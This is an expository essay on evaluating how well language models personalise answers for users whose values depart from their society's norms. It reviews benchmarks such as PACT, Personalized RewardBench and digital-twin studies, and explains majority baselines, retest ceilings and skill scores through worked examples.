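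*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) examines where such inferences go wrong. A language model extracted user attributes, such as "prefers bullet points", from the conversations of 47 real users and 30 synthetic ones, and three annotators judged whether the conversations supported each attribute. The annotators found an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations problematic, compared with those from synthetic conversations. Benchmarks that use synthetic chats therefore make this task look easier than it is.

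Annotators marked 1,225 attributes as uncertain or wrong. Of these, 53.9% were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Another 20.3% lacked visible evidence, and in 16.1% the model mistook details of the task for facts about the user. In one such case, it credited a user with five years of marketing experience that belonged to a fictional job applicant.

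Some of these errors are easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgements and sent the attributes it flagged back for revision. In a trial with 250 attributes, this raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%. But the annotators were strangers who could judge only whether an attribute was plausible, not whether it was true. Marta's wish to be corrected in front of everyone might well strike a stranger as a misreading. A filter trained on such judgements could therefore remove the facts that make a user unusual.

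An accurate user attribute can still be irrelevant to a particular request. Zhang and colleagues paired attributes with new prompts and asked three people and five language models which attributes should affect the answer. Each person marked about 20% as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. Another model, Qwen3-4B, marked a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

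The five models agreed with one another more than the people did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.60 among the models, 0.43 among the people, and only 0.30 between models and people. Agreement among several models therefore doesn't confirm that they have judged relevance correctly. The people were again outside annotators, so it is unknown how many of the attributes the users themselves would have considered relevant.

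### When stated values and actions differ

One woman in the study by Yun and colleagues rated the item about caring for nature a 5, and the model rated it a 2. She thought the model's rating was reasonable, because she cared about nature a lot but didn't do much for it.

The values people state often correlate only weakly with what they report doing or the reasons they give for their choices. In the European data that Borg and Bardi analysed, valuing tradition correlated at 0.27 with self-reported attendance at religious services, which means it accounted for about 7% of the variation in attendance. Kirk and colleagues similarly found only weak correlations between the qualities people said they wanted in an AI model and the ones they gave as reasons for choosing an answer.

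A mismatch between people's stated values and their actions doesn't show that they are mostly hypocrites. Someone who values tradition might work on Sundays but express that value through family customs. Most actions also involve several values at once. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the weak correlations they found may partly reflect the particular conversations, models and task design. Still, some stated values are surely aspirational. Yun and colleagues told participants to answer as they were, not as they would like to be, but one participant thought that survey answers can be a way to feel better about yourself.

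Which record to use depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If it is whether an assistant can predict what the woman will do, her behaviour is the better guide. If it is her values, her own rating matters more, and her behaviour is a reason to ask further questions. An average of the 5 and the 2 would describe neither her values nor her behaviour. The evaluator would have to ask her whether she wants an assistant to help her do more for nature or is content with doing little.

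### Why averages fail unusual users

All these sources leave gaps. One way to fill them is to use the average for people of the same age, gender and nationality, but this estimate is wrong by however far the person is from that average. If teachers like Ruth give fairness an average rating of 3 and she would give it a 6, the estimate is three points too low for her. The average still gives a smaller mean squared error across the whole group than any other single number would, so the method can score well overall while being least accurate for the people furthest from the average.

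A more careful approach blends the person's own score with the group's:

estimate = r × own score + (1 − r) × group average

where r is the reliability of the score. With r at 0.72, a user whose true score is 2 standard deviations above average gets an estimate of 1.44, on average. There is a good reason for pulling scores in like this, since many extreme scores are partly luck. But it also makes people who really are unusual look more ordinary than they are. Asking more questions reduces the problem. By the standard formula, going from three items per value to six would raise the reliability to about 0.84 and the estimate to about 1.67.

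*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* is one of the few projects to choose users for how much their values differ. From 959 Americans who had completed the questionnaire, the researchers chose 152 whose profiles were as far apart as possible. A model's answers fitted a person's profile better when it was told which of their values mattered to the question than when it was told their age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity.

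Averages can also hide the fact that some groups are worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups of Americans choose one model for everybody. When 100 white participants chose, the average rating across the whole US sample tended to be higher than when a representative sample of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off.

An evaluator who has no evidence about one of a user's values can avoid guessing by leaving it blank and dropping the test items that depend on it, or by asking the user. Ruth could answer three more questionnaire items in less than a minute.

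## Building test cases in which the user and society disagree

Once an evaluator knows a user's norms, they can build conflict cases, where the user and society call for different answers. For Marta, who prefers open correction but works in an office where people hint, this takes four steps:

1. State the office's norm and the situation it covers.
2. State Marta's norm for the same situation.
3. Check that the two norms require different actions.
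4. Write answers that are equally good but follow different norms.

### Stating both norms

A description like "People in this office are indirect" is too vague to test anything, because norms depend heavily on the situation. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. What people considered appropriate varied more between situations than between cultures, according to Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025). For example, people everywhere disapprove of wearing headphones at a funeral but don't mind them on the street.

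Norms can depend on even narrower conditions. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, point out that Danes generally avoid small talk on public transport but find it acceptable when the train is late. A norm for Marta's office should be about that specific, such as "nobody here points out a colleague's mistake in front of others". It also needs a date, since norms change.

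An evaluator can learn a population's norms from surveys or from the advice people give each other. Kostiuk and colleagues collected 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. They treat the panel's advice as a reference for Danish norms, though they acknowledge that guests may avoid controversial opinions on air. On average, a panel recommended about seven actions per dilemma and discouraged one or two, so a test item with only two options leaves out much of this advice. To learn the norms of a single office, the evaluator can ask the people who work there.

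Marta's norm has to be equally specific so that it can be compared with the office's rule. For example, it should be "I would point out the wrong figure during the meeting" rather than "I value candour".

### Checking that the norms conflict

People with different values often do the same thing. If the slide had a harmless typo, Marta and her colleagues might all let it go. If a coworker asked for frank feedback in private, everyone in the office might give it. Value-tension scenarios, which set two values against each other, aren't necessarily conflict cases either, because the user and society may rank the two values the same way.

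The simplest check is to show draft items to Marta and a sample of her colleagues, and keep those where her choice differs from a clear majority's. The majority has to be clear because a 55 to 45 split among her colleagues is hardly evidence of a norm.

A test also needs some items on which Marta and the office agree. Otherwise, a chatbot that always recommended defying convention would get a perfect score without taking her values into account.

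### Measuring how unusual the user is

A simple measure of deviation is the distance between the user's score and the population's average, in standard deviations:

z = (user's score − population mean) / population standard deviation

Suppose people rate the statement "colleagues should correct each other openly" from 1 to 6. Marta gives it a 6 and her coworker Paul, also an engineer, gives it a 3. The population figures below are invented.

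| Reference population | Mean | Standard deviation | Marta's z | Paul's z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their office | 3 | 1 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| Engineers in their country | 5 | 1 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| All adults in their country | 4 | 1.5 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

If the evaluator counts anyone at least two standard deviations from the mean as deviant, Marta is deviant compared with the office, Paul is deviant compared with engineers, and neither is deviant compared with the country as a whole, even though their views are the same in each comparison.

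Personality researchers make the same choice when they standardise scores. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compared Czech and Estonian participants only with people of the same sex who were on the same side of 30. A young man with the scores of a typical older woman could look unusual by that method but ordinary in the sample as a whole.

The spread of opinion matters as well as the average. If the office's mean stayed at 3 but its standard deviation fell to 0.5, someone who gave a 4 would be two standard deviations from the mean. If the standard deviation rose to 2, even Marta would be only 1.5 standard deviations from it.

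Measuring deviation across many values at once is harder. In *Cultural Normativity Index*, Vader (2025) measures how closely a person's whole profile of beliefs, values or traits resembles their society's average, and criticises research that treats the members of a culture as interchangeable. One common method is to correlate the two profiles, but a correlation captures only the pattern of scores. If a society's average scores on three values are −1, 0 and +1 and a user's are −2, 0 and +2, the correlation is perfect even though the user's scores are twice as extreme.

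Combining the distances on each value into one figure can also hide a large difference on a single value. Suppose Marta was three standard deviations from the mean on one value and exactly average on 18 others. Her root-mean-square distance would be √(9/19), or about 0.7, compared with a typical figure of about 1, so she would look more conventional than most people. An evaluator choosing test items about candour needs her deviation on that value.

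Averages can also help when scoring an overall profile. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* separates *normative accuracy*, which comes from knowing what people are generally like, from *distinctive accuracy*, which comes from knowing how a particular person differs from them. Conflict cases separate the two through the choice of questions rather than by adjusting scores.

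### How PACT works

Borah and colleagues built conflict cases on a large scale for their test, PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off). The five-country survey described earlier was part of the same project.

Borah and colleagues took the norms from two existing datasets. *NormAd* (2024), which tests how language models judge the acceptability of social situations, supplied 2,633 scenarios from 75 countries, mainly about etiquette. CultureAtlas, which draws on Wikipedia, supplied 4,007 from 149 countries. They discarded another 6,868 CultureAtlas entries, mostly because the entries were purely factual or didn't give anyone a choice to make.

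For each norm, GPT-4o then wrote a conflicting personal preference. In one scenario, guests in India usually wait for the host before eating, but one guest would rather start while the food is hot. GPT-4o was instructed to base each preference on convenience, habit, or a personal value or style, and not to mock the custom.

Each scenario has an *actor*, who decides what to do, and a *receiver*, whose country determines the norm. Borah and colleagues varied both people's age and gender, and whether the actor came from the receiver's country, a nearby one or a distant one. This gave 48 versions of each scenario and 318,720 items in total. They also varied who held the preference. The table applies the three configurations to an office where people correct each other privately.

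| Configuration | Person who spotted the error (actor) | Person who made it (receiver) |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Wants to raise it openly | Wants a private word |
| C2 | Wants to have a private word | Wants to hear it openly |
| C3 | Wants to raise it openly | Wants to hear it openly |

The model chooses between "follow culture" and "allow preference". If the user is the actor, C1 and C3 are the cases in which the user and society disagree. C1 is harder because the other person sides with society. In C2 the user agrees with society, so a model that chooses "allow preference" there is siding with someone other than the user.

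PACT gives the model both the norm and the preference, so it tests how the model weighs them, not whether it can work out what a user wants. The prompt also tells the model to allow the preference if it is "acceptable", so a model could correctly identify what the actor wants and still answer "follow culture" because it judges the preference unacceptable. Borah and colleagues also don't treat either answer as correct, so the results describe a model's tendencies rather than its accuracy.

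### Which models favoured the norm

Borah and colleagues tested six models, and the table gives the share of items on which each one allowed the preference.

| Model | CultureAtlas items | NormAd items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 24% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3% | 21% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 13% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 1% |

They describe Llama and GPT as favouring personal preferences, and Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek as favouring norms. Llama and GPT favour personal preferences only relative to the other three, since every model in these results followed the norm more often than not.

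The rates also depend on the set-up. In a separate comparison of prompts with different amounts of demographic detail, Llama allowed the preference 74–78% of the time. Mistral allowed it about 1% of the time in the main test, but chose it 43% of the time when Borah and colleagues asked what it would personally do, as in their human survey. On the same personal-choice question, OLMo followed the norm 42% of the time when the norm was listed first and 88% when it was listed second. An evaluator should therefore run each item in both orders and with more than one wording.

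Models were much more willing to allow a preference that both people shared. Across larger versions of the open models, the average rate was 1.9% in C1, 8.7% in C2 and 26.2% in C3. A user who disagrees with everyone else involved got the least support, and averaging the three configurations would hide this. Models also gave actors from the receiver's own country less latitude than they gave foreigners, which disadvantages people who differ from their own society.

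The reason for a preference made little difference. On average, the models allowed 23.5% of preferences about more serious matters, such as health, diet or privacy, and 24.4% of those about minor convenience. Borah and colleagues sorted the preferences by keyword, so the categories are rough, and the more serious preferences may have conflicted with stricter norms. Still, a good adviser would usually treat a dietary restriction differently from a wish to save time.

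Instruction tuning, which trains a raw text predictor to follow instructions, moved the models in different directions. Llama moved furthest towards allowing preferences, and Qwen moved slightly that way. Mistral moved furthest towards following norms, and DeepSeek also became more norm-following. Llama may have shifted because its developers trained it on human preferences for helpfulness, which could favour the user's wishes. Borah and colleagues based this explanation on the models' public documentation and caution that it doesn't establish a cause.

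All six models are small or inexpensive and well behind today's best, so these rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. Rates were not consistently higher or lower in larger versions of the models. Llama's average rate fell from 34% to 29%, while Qwen's rose from 13% to 17%.

### What people chose

The human study used 63 of the NormAd scenarios. Each of the 200 participants answered the two questions on personal choice and social appropriateness for seven scenarios. Borah and colleagues report 4,098 valid judgements. Those answers would total only 2,800, so the reported figure probably includes other responses, such as ratings of how important the norm and the preference were.

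| Participants' country | Would choose the preference themselves | Thought most people would find it appropriate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

The largest gaps, in Brazil and South Africa, go in opposite directions. The gaps don't follow the usual ranking of countries by individualism, since the United States ranks highest of the five but has a negative gap. Borah and colleagues suggest that people sometimes choose the polite option even when they don't think it is required.

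The two questions can get opposite answers about the same norm. In a scenario about being offered coffee late in the day in Brazil, 80% of local participants thought accepting was the appropriate thing to do, but only 20% would accept it themselves. Someone who declines breaks what people believe to be the norm but does what most of them would do. An evaluator building a conflict case would therefore have to specify whether "society" refers to what people think is appropriate or to what they would do.

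Agreement was about 80% on scenarios set in participants' own country, compared with 89–91% for nearby countries and about 88% for distant ones. The groups seem to have been very small, because many of the percentages for individual scenarios are figures like 20% and 66.7%. Small groups inflate agreement. If five people each tossed a coin, an average of 69% would get the more common result. If the groups were similar in size, the difference between home and abroad is more informative than the levels.

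Borah and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which scenarios divide people. They had each model answer as people of various ages, genders and countries, and checked whether its answers varied more on the scenarios where participants disagreed more. The highest correlation was only 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Each scenario had so few participants that the measure of human disagreement is noisy, which would lower the correlation even for a model that predicted disagreement well.

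Some of the individual mismatches are hard to explain as noise. In one scenario, a friend at a Brazilian market waves the actor to the front of a queue. At least 83% of participants would have kept their place, but on average the models chose that option no more than 20% of the time. A model that misjudges what most people do would be a poor source for society's position in a test case.

### Preferences without people

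PACT's main limit is that a model wrote the preferences. Four annotators checked a sample of 200 items and found 96% of the preferences plausible and all of them distinct from the norm. But a preference can be plausible without anyone holding it, and nobody asked people who do hold these preferences how strongly they feel or when they would make an exception. The human study doesn't fill this gap because its participants were reacting to somebody else's preference. For example, a person who doesn't mind cold food has little reason to start eating before the host.

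A test case can set a user's preferred action against a local custom even when the user and society want the same thing. In one of PACT's examples, the polite thing to do at a family dinner in Ukraine is to finish the meal and compliment the host, but the guest prefers to leave some food on the plate to show satisfaction. A real guest with that goal would probably finish the meal once they learned the custom. An evaluator could catch such cases by telling a real user about the custom and asking whether they still wanted to depart from it.

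Starting with real people would be slower but safer. The evaluator would first elicit a norm that someone like Marta holds, then look for situations where it conflicts with the norms of the people around her.

### Holding quality equal

PACT compares two short actions, but chatbots usually give longer answers, which can be better or worse for reasons unrelated to the user. If the answer that suits Marta is also clearer and more accurate, a judge could pick it without knowing anything about her.

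In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this. They took 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society from the LaMP-QA dataset. Each question comes from a different user and has a rubric listing about five things that this user needs the answer to address. Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. In one example, a user with a problem at work needed advice on talking to their supervisor, and the second answer covered only technical matters.

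Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and Ma and colleagues had the unsatisfactory ones rewritten. The table gives the range of average ratings across the three subjects.

| Quality | Answer that follows the rubric | Answer that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the user's rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

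The answers differ mostly in how well they fit the user. They are close in general quality, though the answer that fits the user is also 0.3 to 0.7 points better on every other measure.

Ma and colleagues then tested whether reward models, which score answers during training, and general chatbots could pick the answer that followed the rubric. Gemini-3-Flash did best, scoring 75.9% on lifestyle questions, where guessing would give 50%. The models received no information about the user in this test, so none of that advantage over guessing came from understanding the person. Ma and colleagues attribute it to users often wanting what most people would want, such as sensible advice about a supervisor. The small difference in quality may also have helped.

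Writing style could also hint at the right answer. A simple classifier that used only common function words, such as "the" and "of", picked the right answer 61–65% of the time. But when Ma and colleagues had another model reword all the answers, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so the reward models probably weren't relying much on wording.

When Gemini-3-Flash received the rubric, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. This confirms that the pairs have a clear answer, although the same model had written them from the same rubrics. Reward models became less accurate when given the user's raw history. They did better when another model first used the history to predict what the user would want from the answer, and often scored higher than with no history. That improvement is better evidence of personalisation than the main accuracy figure.

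Personalized RewardBench controls quality much better than PACT does and draws on needs that real users stated, but it wasn't designed around disagreement with society. To find such cases, an evaluator could show its pairs of answers to people who know nothing about the user and keep the pairs where most people prefer the answer that avoids the rubric.

Another way to control quality is to avoid writing a deliberately unsuitable answer. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) collected eight answers from strong models to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts, then simulated users by combining the scores of ten reward models in different proportions. In a population of 1,000 such users, one answer won a majority of votes on only about half the prompts. When a single reward model judged the answers on behalf of 1,000 described personas, one answer won a majority on close to 90% of prompts.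 Evaluators who ask a model to play unusual users may therefore get rather conventional ones. However, *PersonalLLM* doesn't claim that its simulated users are realistic, and a mixture of reward models has no stated norm to compare with society's.

For Marta's conflict case, the evaluator could write two short scripts that both give the correct figure, one for speaking up in the meeting and one for speaking privately afterwards. Marta should rate the first about as highly as her colleagues rate the second. If everyone, including Marta, thinks one script is badly written, the evaluator should rewrite it before testing any model.

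## Scoring predictions against the average person and the user's own consistency

Suppose Marta answers 100 two-option questions about how people should behave at work, and agrees with the majority of her office on 80 of them. The other 20 are conflict cases. An evaluator asks a personalised model to predict her answers, and it correctly predicts 70 of the 80 agreements and 14 of the 20 conflict cases. How good that result is depends on what the evaluator compares it with.

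An obvious comparison is the majority baseline, the score of a predictor that always gives the office's most common answer. It uses no information about Marta and gets 80%. The evaluator can also ask Marta the same questions again two weeks later. If she repeats 90 of her answers, 90% is her retest ceiling, a practical upper limit on how well anyone could predict her. A skill score combines the two comparisons:

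skill score = (model − majority baseline) / (retest ceiling − majority baseline)

A skill score of 0 means the model predicts Marta's answers no better than assuming she would answer like the average person, and 1 means it matches her answers as often as she does when asked the same questions again.

| | Majority baseline | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where Marta agrees with the office | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
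| Correct on conflict cases | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy divided by the 90% ceiling | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Skill score | 0 | 0.40 |

The personalised model predicts 14 more conflict cases correctly than the baseline but 10 fewer ordinary ones, so its lead in overall accuracy is only four points. If Marta mostly wanted help with matters on which she is conventional, the baseline would serve her better.

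The model's 70% on conflict cases leaves out those 10 losses. One remedy is to average the accuracy on the two kinds of item, which gives 79% for the personalised model and 50% for a predictor that always follows or always opposes the majority.

Dividing by the ceiling allows for Marta's inconsistency, but it makes every score look high. The baseline scores 0.89 despite getting every conflict case wrong, so a score of 0.93 is much less impressive than it sounds.

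The skill score corrects for this, but it doesn't show which items the improvement came from. A model that got all 80 ordinary items right and only 4 of the 20 conflict cases would also score 84% overall and 0.40 for skill. An evaluator who cares about Marta's unusual views therefore also needs the accuracy on conflict cases.

A hundred questions is also a small test. Random guessing between two answers would get at least 14 of the 20 conflict cases right about 6% of the time. The personalised model and the baseline differ on 24 items. If each were equally likely to be right on those items, the personalised model would outscore the baseline by at least the observed margin about 27% of the time.

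### How firm is the ceiling?

A model can score above Marta's retest ceiling. Suppose she has a settled view on every question but a 5% chance of ticking the wrong box each time. She would repeat about 90% of her answers (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), but a model that predicted her real views perfectly would match 95% of her first set. Using 95% as the ceiling would lower the personalised model's skill score from 0.40 to 0.27. But she might also remember some of her earlier answers and repeat them to be consistent, which would make the ceiling too high.

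Slips also create false conflict cases. On the same assumptions, about 4 of Marta's 20 unusual answers would be mistakes, so a model with perfect knowledge of her views would get only about 16 of the 20 right. The evaluator can remove most of these mistakes by keeping only the conflict cases where she gave the same unusual answer both times, since she would make the same slip twice on fewer than one question in the whole test.

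### Predicting answers to the World Values Survey

Jiang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o did slightly worse than the majority baseline, called their dataset IndieValueCatalog. They turned the possible answers to 253 World Values Survey questions into 929 statements, such as "I feel very secure these days." An easier version merges similar answers, leaving 567 statements. The dataset covers 93,279 people, with about 242 statements for each.

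Each test used 50 to 200 of a person's statements to predict 39 other answers, covering 13 topics from religion to migration. The tests were run with three different sets of questions. The table shows accuracy for the 800 test respondents.

| Method | Broad answer options | Detailed answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45% | 28% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65% | 49% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 55% | 33% |
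| GPT-4o, told only their demographics | 60% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 of their statements | 63% | 36% |
| Most common answer among the people most similar to them | 74% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on other people's answers | 75% | 61% |

On the broad options, the ten untrained models scored between about 56% and 65%, and none beat the majority baseline. On the detailed options, GPT-4o scored 13 points below the baseline. People's unpredictability can't fully explain these results, because a small model trained on other respondents' answers did much better with the same 200 statements. The World Values Survey interviews each person only once, so we can't calculate a retest ceiling or a skill score.

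Information about the person improved predictions a lot on some topics and not at all on others. When GPT-4o was given 200 statements about a person, its accuracy on religious values rose from 37% to 73%, but its accuracy on economic values stayed at 58%. An average over all 13 topics would be a poor guide to how well the model would serve a user with unusual economic views.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much each model's accuracy varied between groups of people. They divided people into groups in 13 ways, such as by income or continent, and calculated the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the groups for each way. The average of the 13 results is the model's Value Inequity Index. Llama-3.1-70B and a version of GPT-4o both had an overall accuracy of 63.7%, but Llama's index was 1.94 and GPT-4o's was 2.87, so Llama's accuracy varied less between groups.

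Some of the unevenness across groups comes from the people rather than the model. Llama-3.1-8B did best on respondents from Oceania, who all lived in New Zealand and gave answers more alike than those from other continents. Groups whose members agree with one another are easier to predict, whatever the method. Subtracting each group's majority baseline would separate this effect from the model's errors. The index also compares group averages, so a New Zealander with unusual values hardly affects it.

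### Which majority?

The worldwide majority is an easy baseline to beat if people in different countries give different answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses a harder baseline, which predicts each person's answer from the most common answer among others with similar demographics. Four models were given the same demographics and made their own predictions. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the baseline was right 59% of the time and the best model tied with it. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, the baseline was right 39% of the time and the best model 28%.

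The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much newer than those in Jiang and colleagues' study. All four models' predictions depended more on demographics than people's actual views do. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' predictions. This is especially bad for someone unusual for their group, because the model in effect makes the group's members more like each other and less like that person.

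The same problem appears when researchers predict group averages instead of individual answers. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), a baseline that predicted the overall survey average for every demographic group was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 comparisons, even though it contained no information about how the groups differed.

Models sometimes beat the majority baseline. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), the majority baseline scored 47% on a Mandarin-language survey, the best language model 52%, and a conventional model trained on the survey's own data 58%. But wrong guesses about someone's values matter most on topics like sovereignty. On a question about sovereignty, the trained model scored 56% and the language models averaged 23%, close to the 25% expected from guessing across the whole survey.

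The right baseline for Marta is the majority view in whichever population she is said to differ from. An evaluator testing whether a model can tell her apart from her office should use the office's majority view, not the national one.

### Digital twins with a real ceiling

A digital twin is a model that answers questions as a particular person would, usually by drawing on a long record of what that person has said. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then took the General Social Survey and a personality test and played several economic games, and they repeated everything but the interview two weeks later.

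An early version of the study reported that the twins predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people repeated their own. That figure is hard to interpret without a majority baseline. A revision from November 2026 adds one, which makes a proper skill score possible, and replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracies.

| Method | Accuracy on 150 survey questions | Divided by ceiling | Skill score |
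|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Twin given demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, given the same information | 75.2% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

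The demographic twin's skill score shows that it predicts barely better than the majority answer, even though it reaches 0.76 of the ceiling. The twin with the interview and survey answers closes two-thirds of the gap between the majority baseline and the ceiling. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can learn what is distinctive about a person.

The accuracies also put a lower limit on how often that twin predicted unconventional answers correctly. The most common answer was wrong 40.7% of the time. Even if the twin got every conventional answer right, the other 13.5 percentage points of its accuracy must have come from unconventional answers, so it got about a third of those right. The true share could be much higher, since the twin probably missed some conventional answers.

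Part of the improvement came from finding answers in the interview rather than understanding the person. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but a model still classified about 10% of the remaining questions as explicitly answered in the interviews and 41% as at least implicitly answered. For political attitudes and votes, only 26% were at least implicitly answered. Finding an answer that someone has already given is useful in a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence that the model could predict their view on something new.

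The ceiling on accuracy also differs between people. When Park and colleagues grouped participants by political ideology, the twin's accuracy differed by 5.2 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted groups. But participants' consistency with their own earlier answers also varied by 5.2 points across ideological groups. Some users are harder to predict because their answers are less stable, so an evaluator should measure each user's ceiling instead of using an average.

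Three of the researchers, including Park, co-founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and two others have financial interests in this kind of work. They collected the data before founding the companies but made the revisions afterwards.

### Twins on unfamiliar questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public dataset for building digital twins. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and decisions. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, then predicted participants' answers to 88 withheld questions, mostly from classic experiments on biases in judgement. Participants answered those questions again at least two weeks later.

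The twins scored 71.7%, people's consistency with themselves was 81.7%, and the ratio was about 88%. Random guessing scored 59.2%, which would already be 72% of the ceiling. The random score is so high because Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit on numerical questions:

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 83%. If people's answers were spread evenly over a continuous scale, random guesses would average 67% and always choosing the midpoint would average 75%. A twin can therefore beat random guessing by staying near the middle, which makes random guessing a weak baseline.

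In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues gave the twins a harder test by running 19 new studies with 1,784 of the original participants. The team included several of the dataset's creators. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, political donations and misinformation. The main tests used GPT-4.1.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
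|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Nearly all of the improvement over random answers came from the model's general knowledge of how people respond. Adding the full personal record raised its accuracy by 0.014, and the record's 0.002 advantage over demographics alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation of 0.197 is also low, and squaring it suggests that the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the differences between people on a typical outcome.

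Personal data improved correlation more than accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain why with an example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a full twin might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so the two models are equally accurate, but only the twin's predictions show which person feels less in control.

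On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented. The twins also tended to be more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Being moderate in these ways is not the same as having conventional values, but the pattern is a reason for caution in using the twins' average accuracy as evidence about unusual users.

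### Correlating across questions or across people

Park and colleagues had earlier reported correlations much higher than 0.197, but Peng and colleagues point out that the two studies calculated different things. Park and colleagues correlated predictions with actual answers across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues correlated them across people for each question.

To see the difference, suppose a model predicts the office's average answers for both Marta and her coworker Paul.

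| Statement, rated from 1 to 6 | Marta | Paul | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a coworker's money is wrong | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Meetings should start on time | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Colleagues should correct each other openly | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Reading a coworker's private messages is fine | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Across the four statements, the predictions correlate at 0.79 with Marta's answers and 0.95 with Paul's. The model has learned to predict objections to theft and snooping, which nearly everyone shares. But it gives Marta and Paul the same prediction on the statement about open correction, so the correlation across people is undefined for that statement. Peng and colleagues counted such cases as zero.

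This happens with real data too. Participants in Twin-2K-500 rated themselves 4.0 out of 5 for agreeableness on average and 2.7 for neuroticism, so a model given only those averages will rank the two traits correctly for most people. In the study by Park and colleagues, twins given only demographic information had a correlation of 0.73 on personality traits. Their average error was 0.65 points, the same as the error from predicting the sample average for everyone.

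In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both correlations for the same twins. They reran the Twin-2K-500 tasks with six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce.

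An evaluator with only one user can't correlate across people, but can still remove what everyone has in common by subtracting the population's average for each question from both the user's answer and the prediction. Marta's answer on open correction is 3 points above the office average of 3, while the prediction equals that average, so it clearly doesn't capture how she differs from the office.

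### Matching averages without knowing who departs from them

Researchers often check a simulation by testing whether it reproduces an experiment's result. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, show that this check provides little information about individuals. They ask whether a digital twin is "statistically substitutable", meaning that its predictions could replace some human answers in a study without making the result less precise or less valid.

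In each of 12 experiments, Twin-2K-500 compared two groups of people who had seen different versions of a question. It first checked whether the digital twins reproduced the average difference between the groups. It then subtracted each group's average from its members' answers, did the same for the twins, and correlated the remainders. This correlation shows whether the twins predicted which people would answer above or below their group's average.

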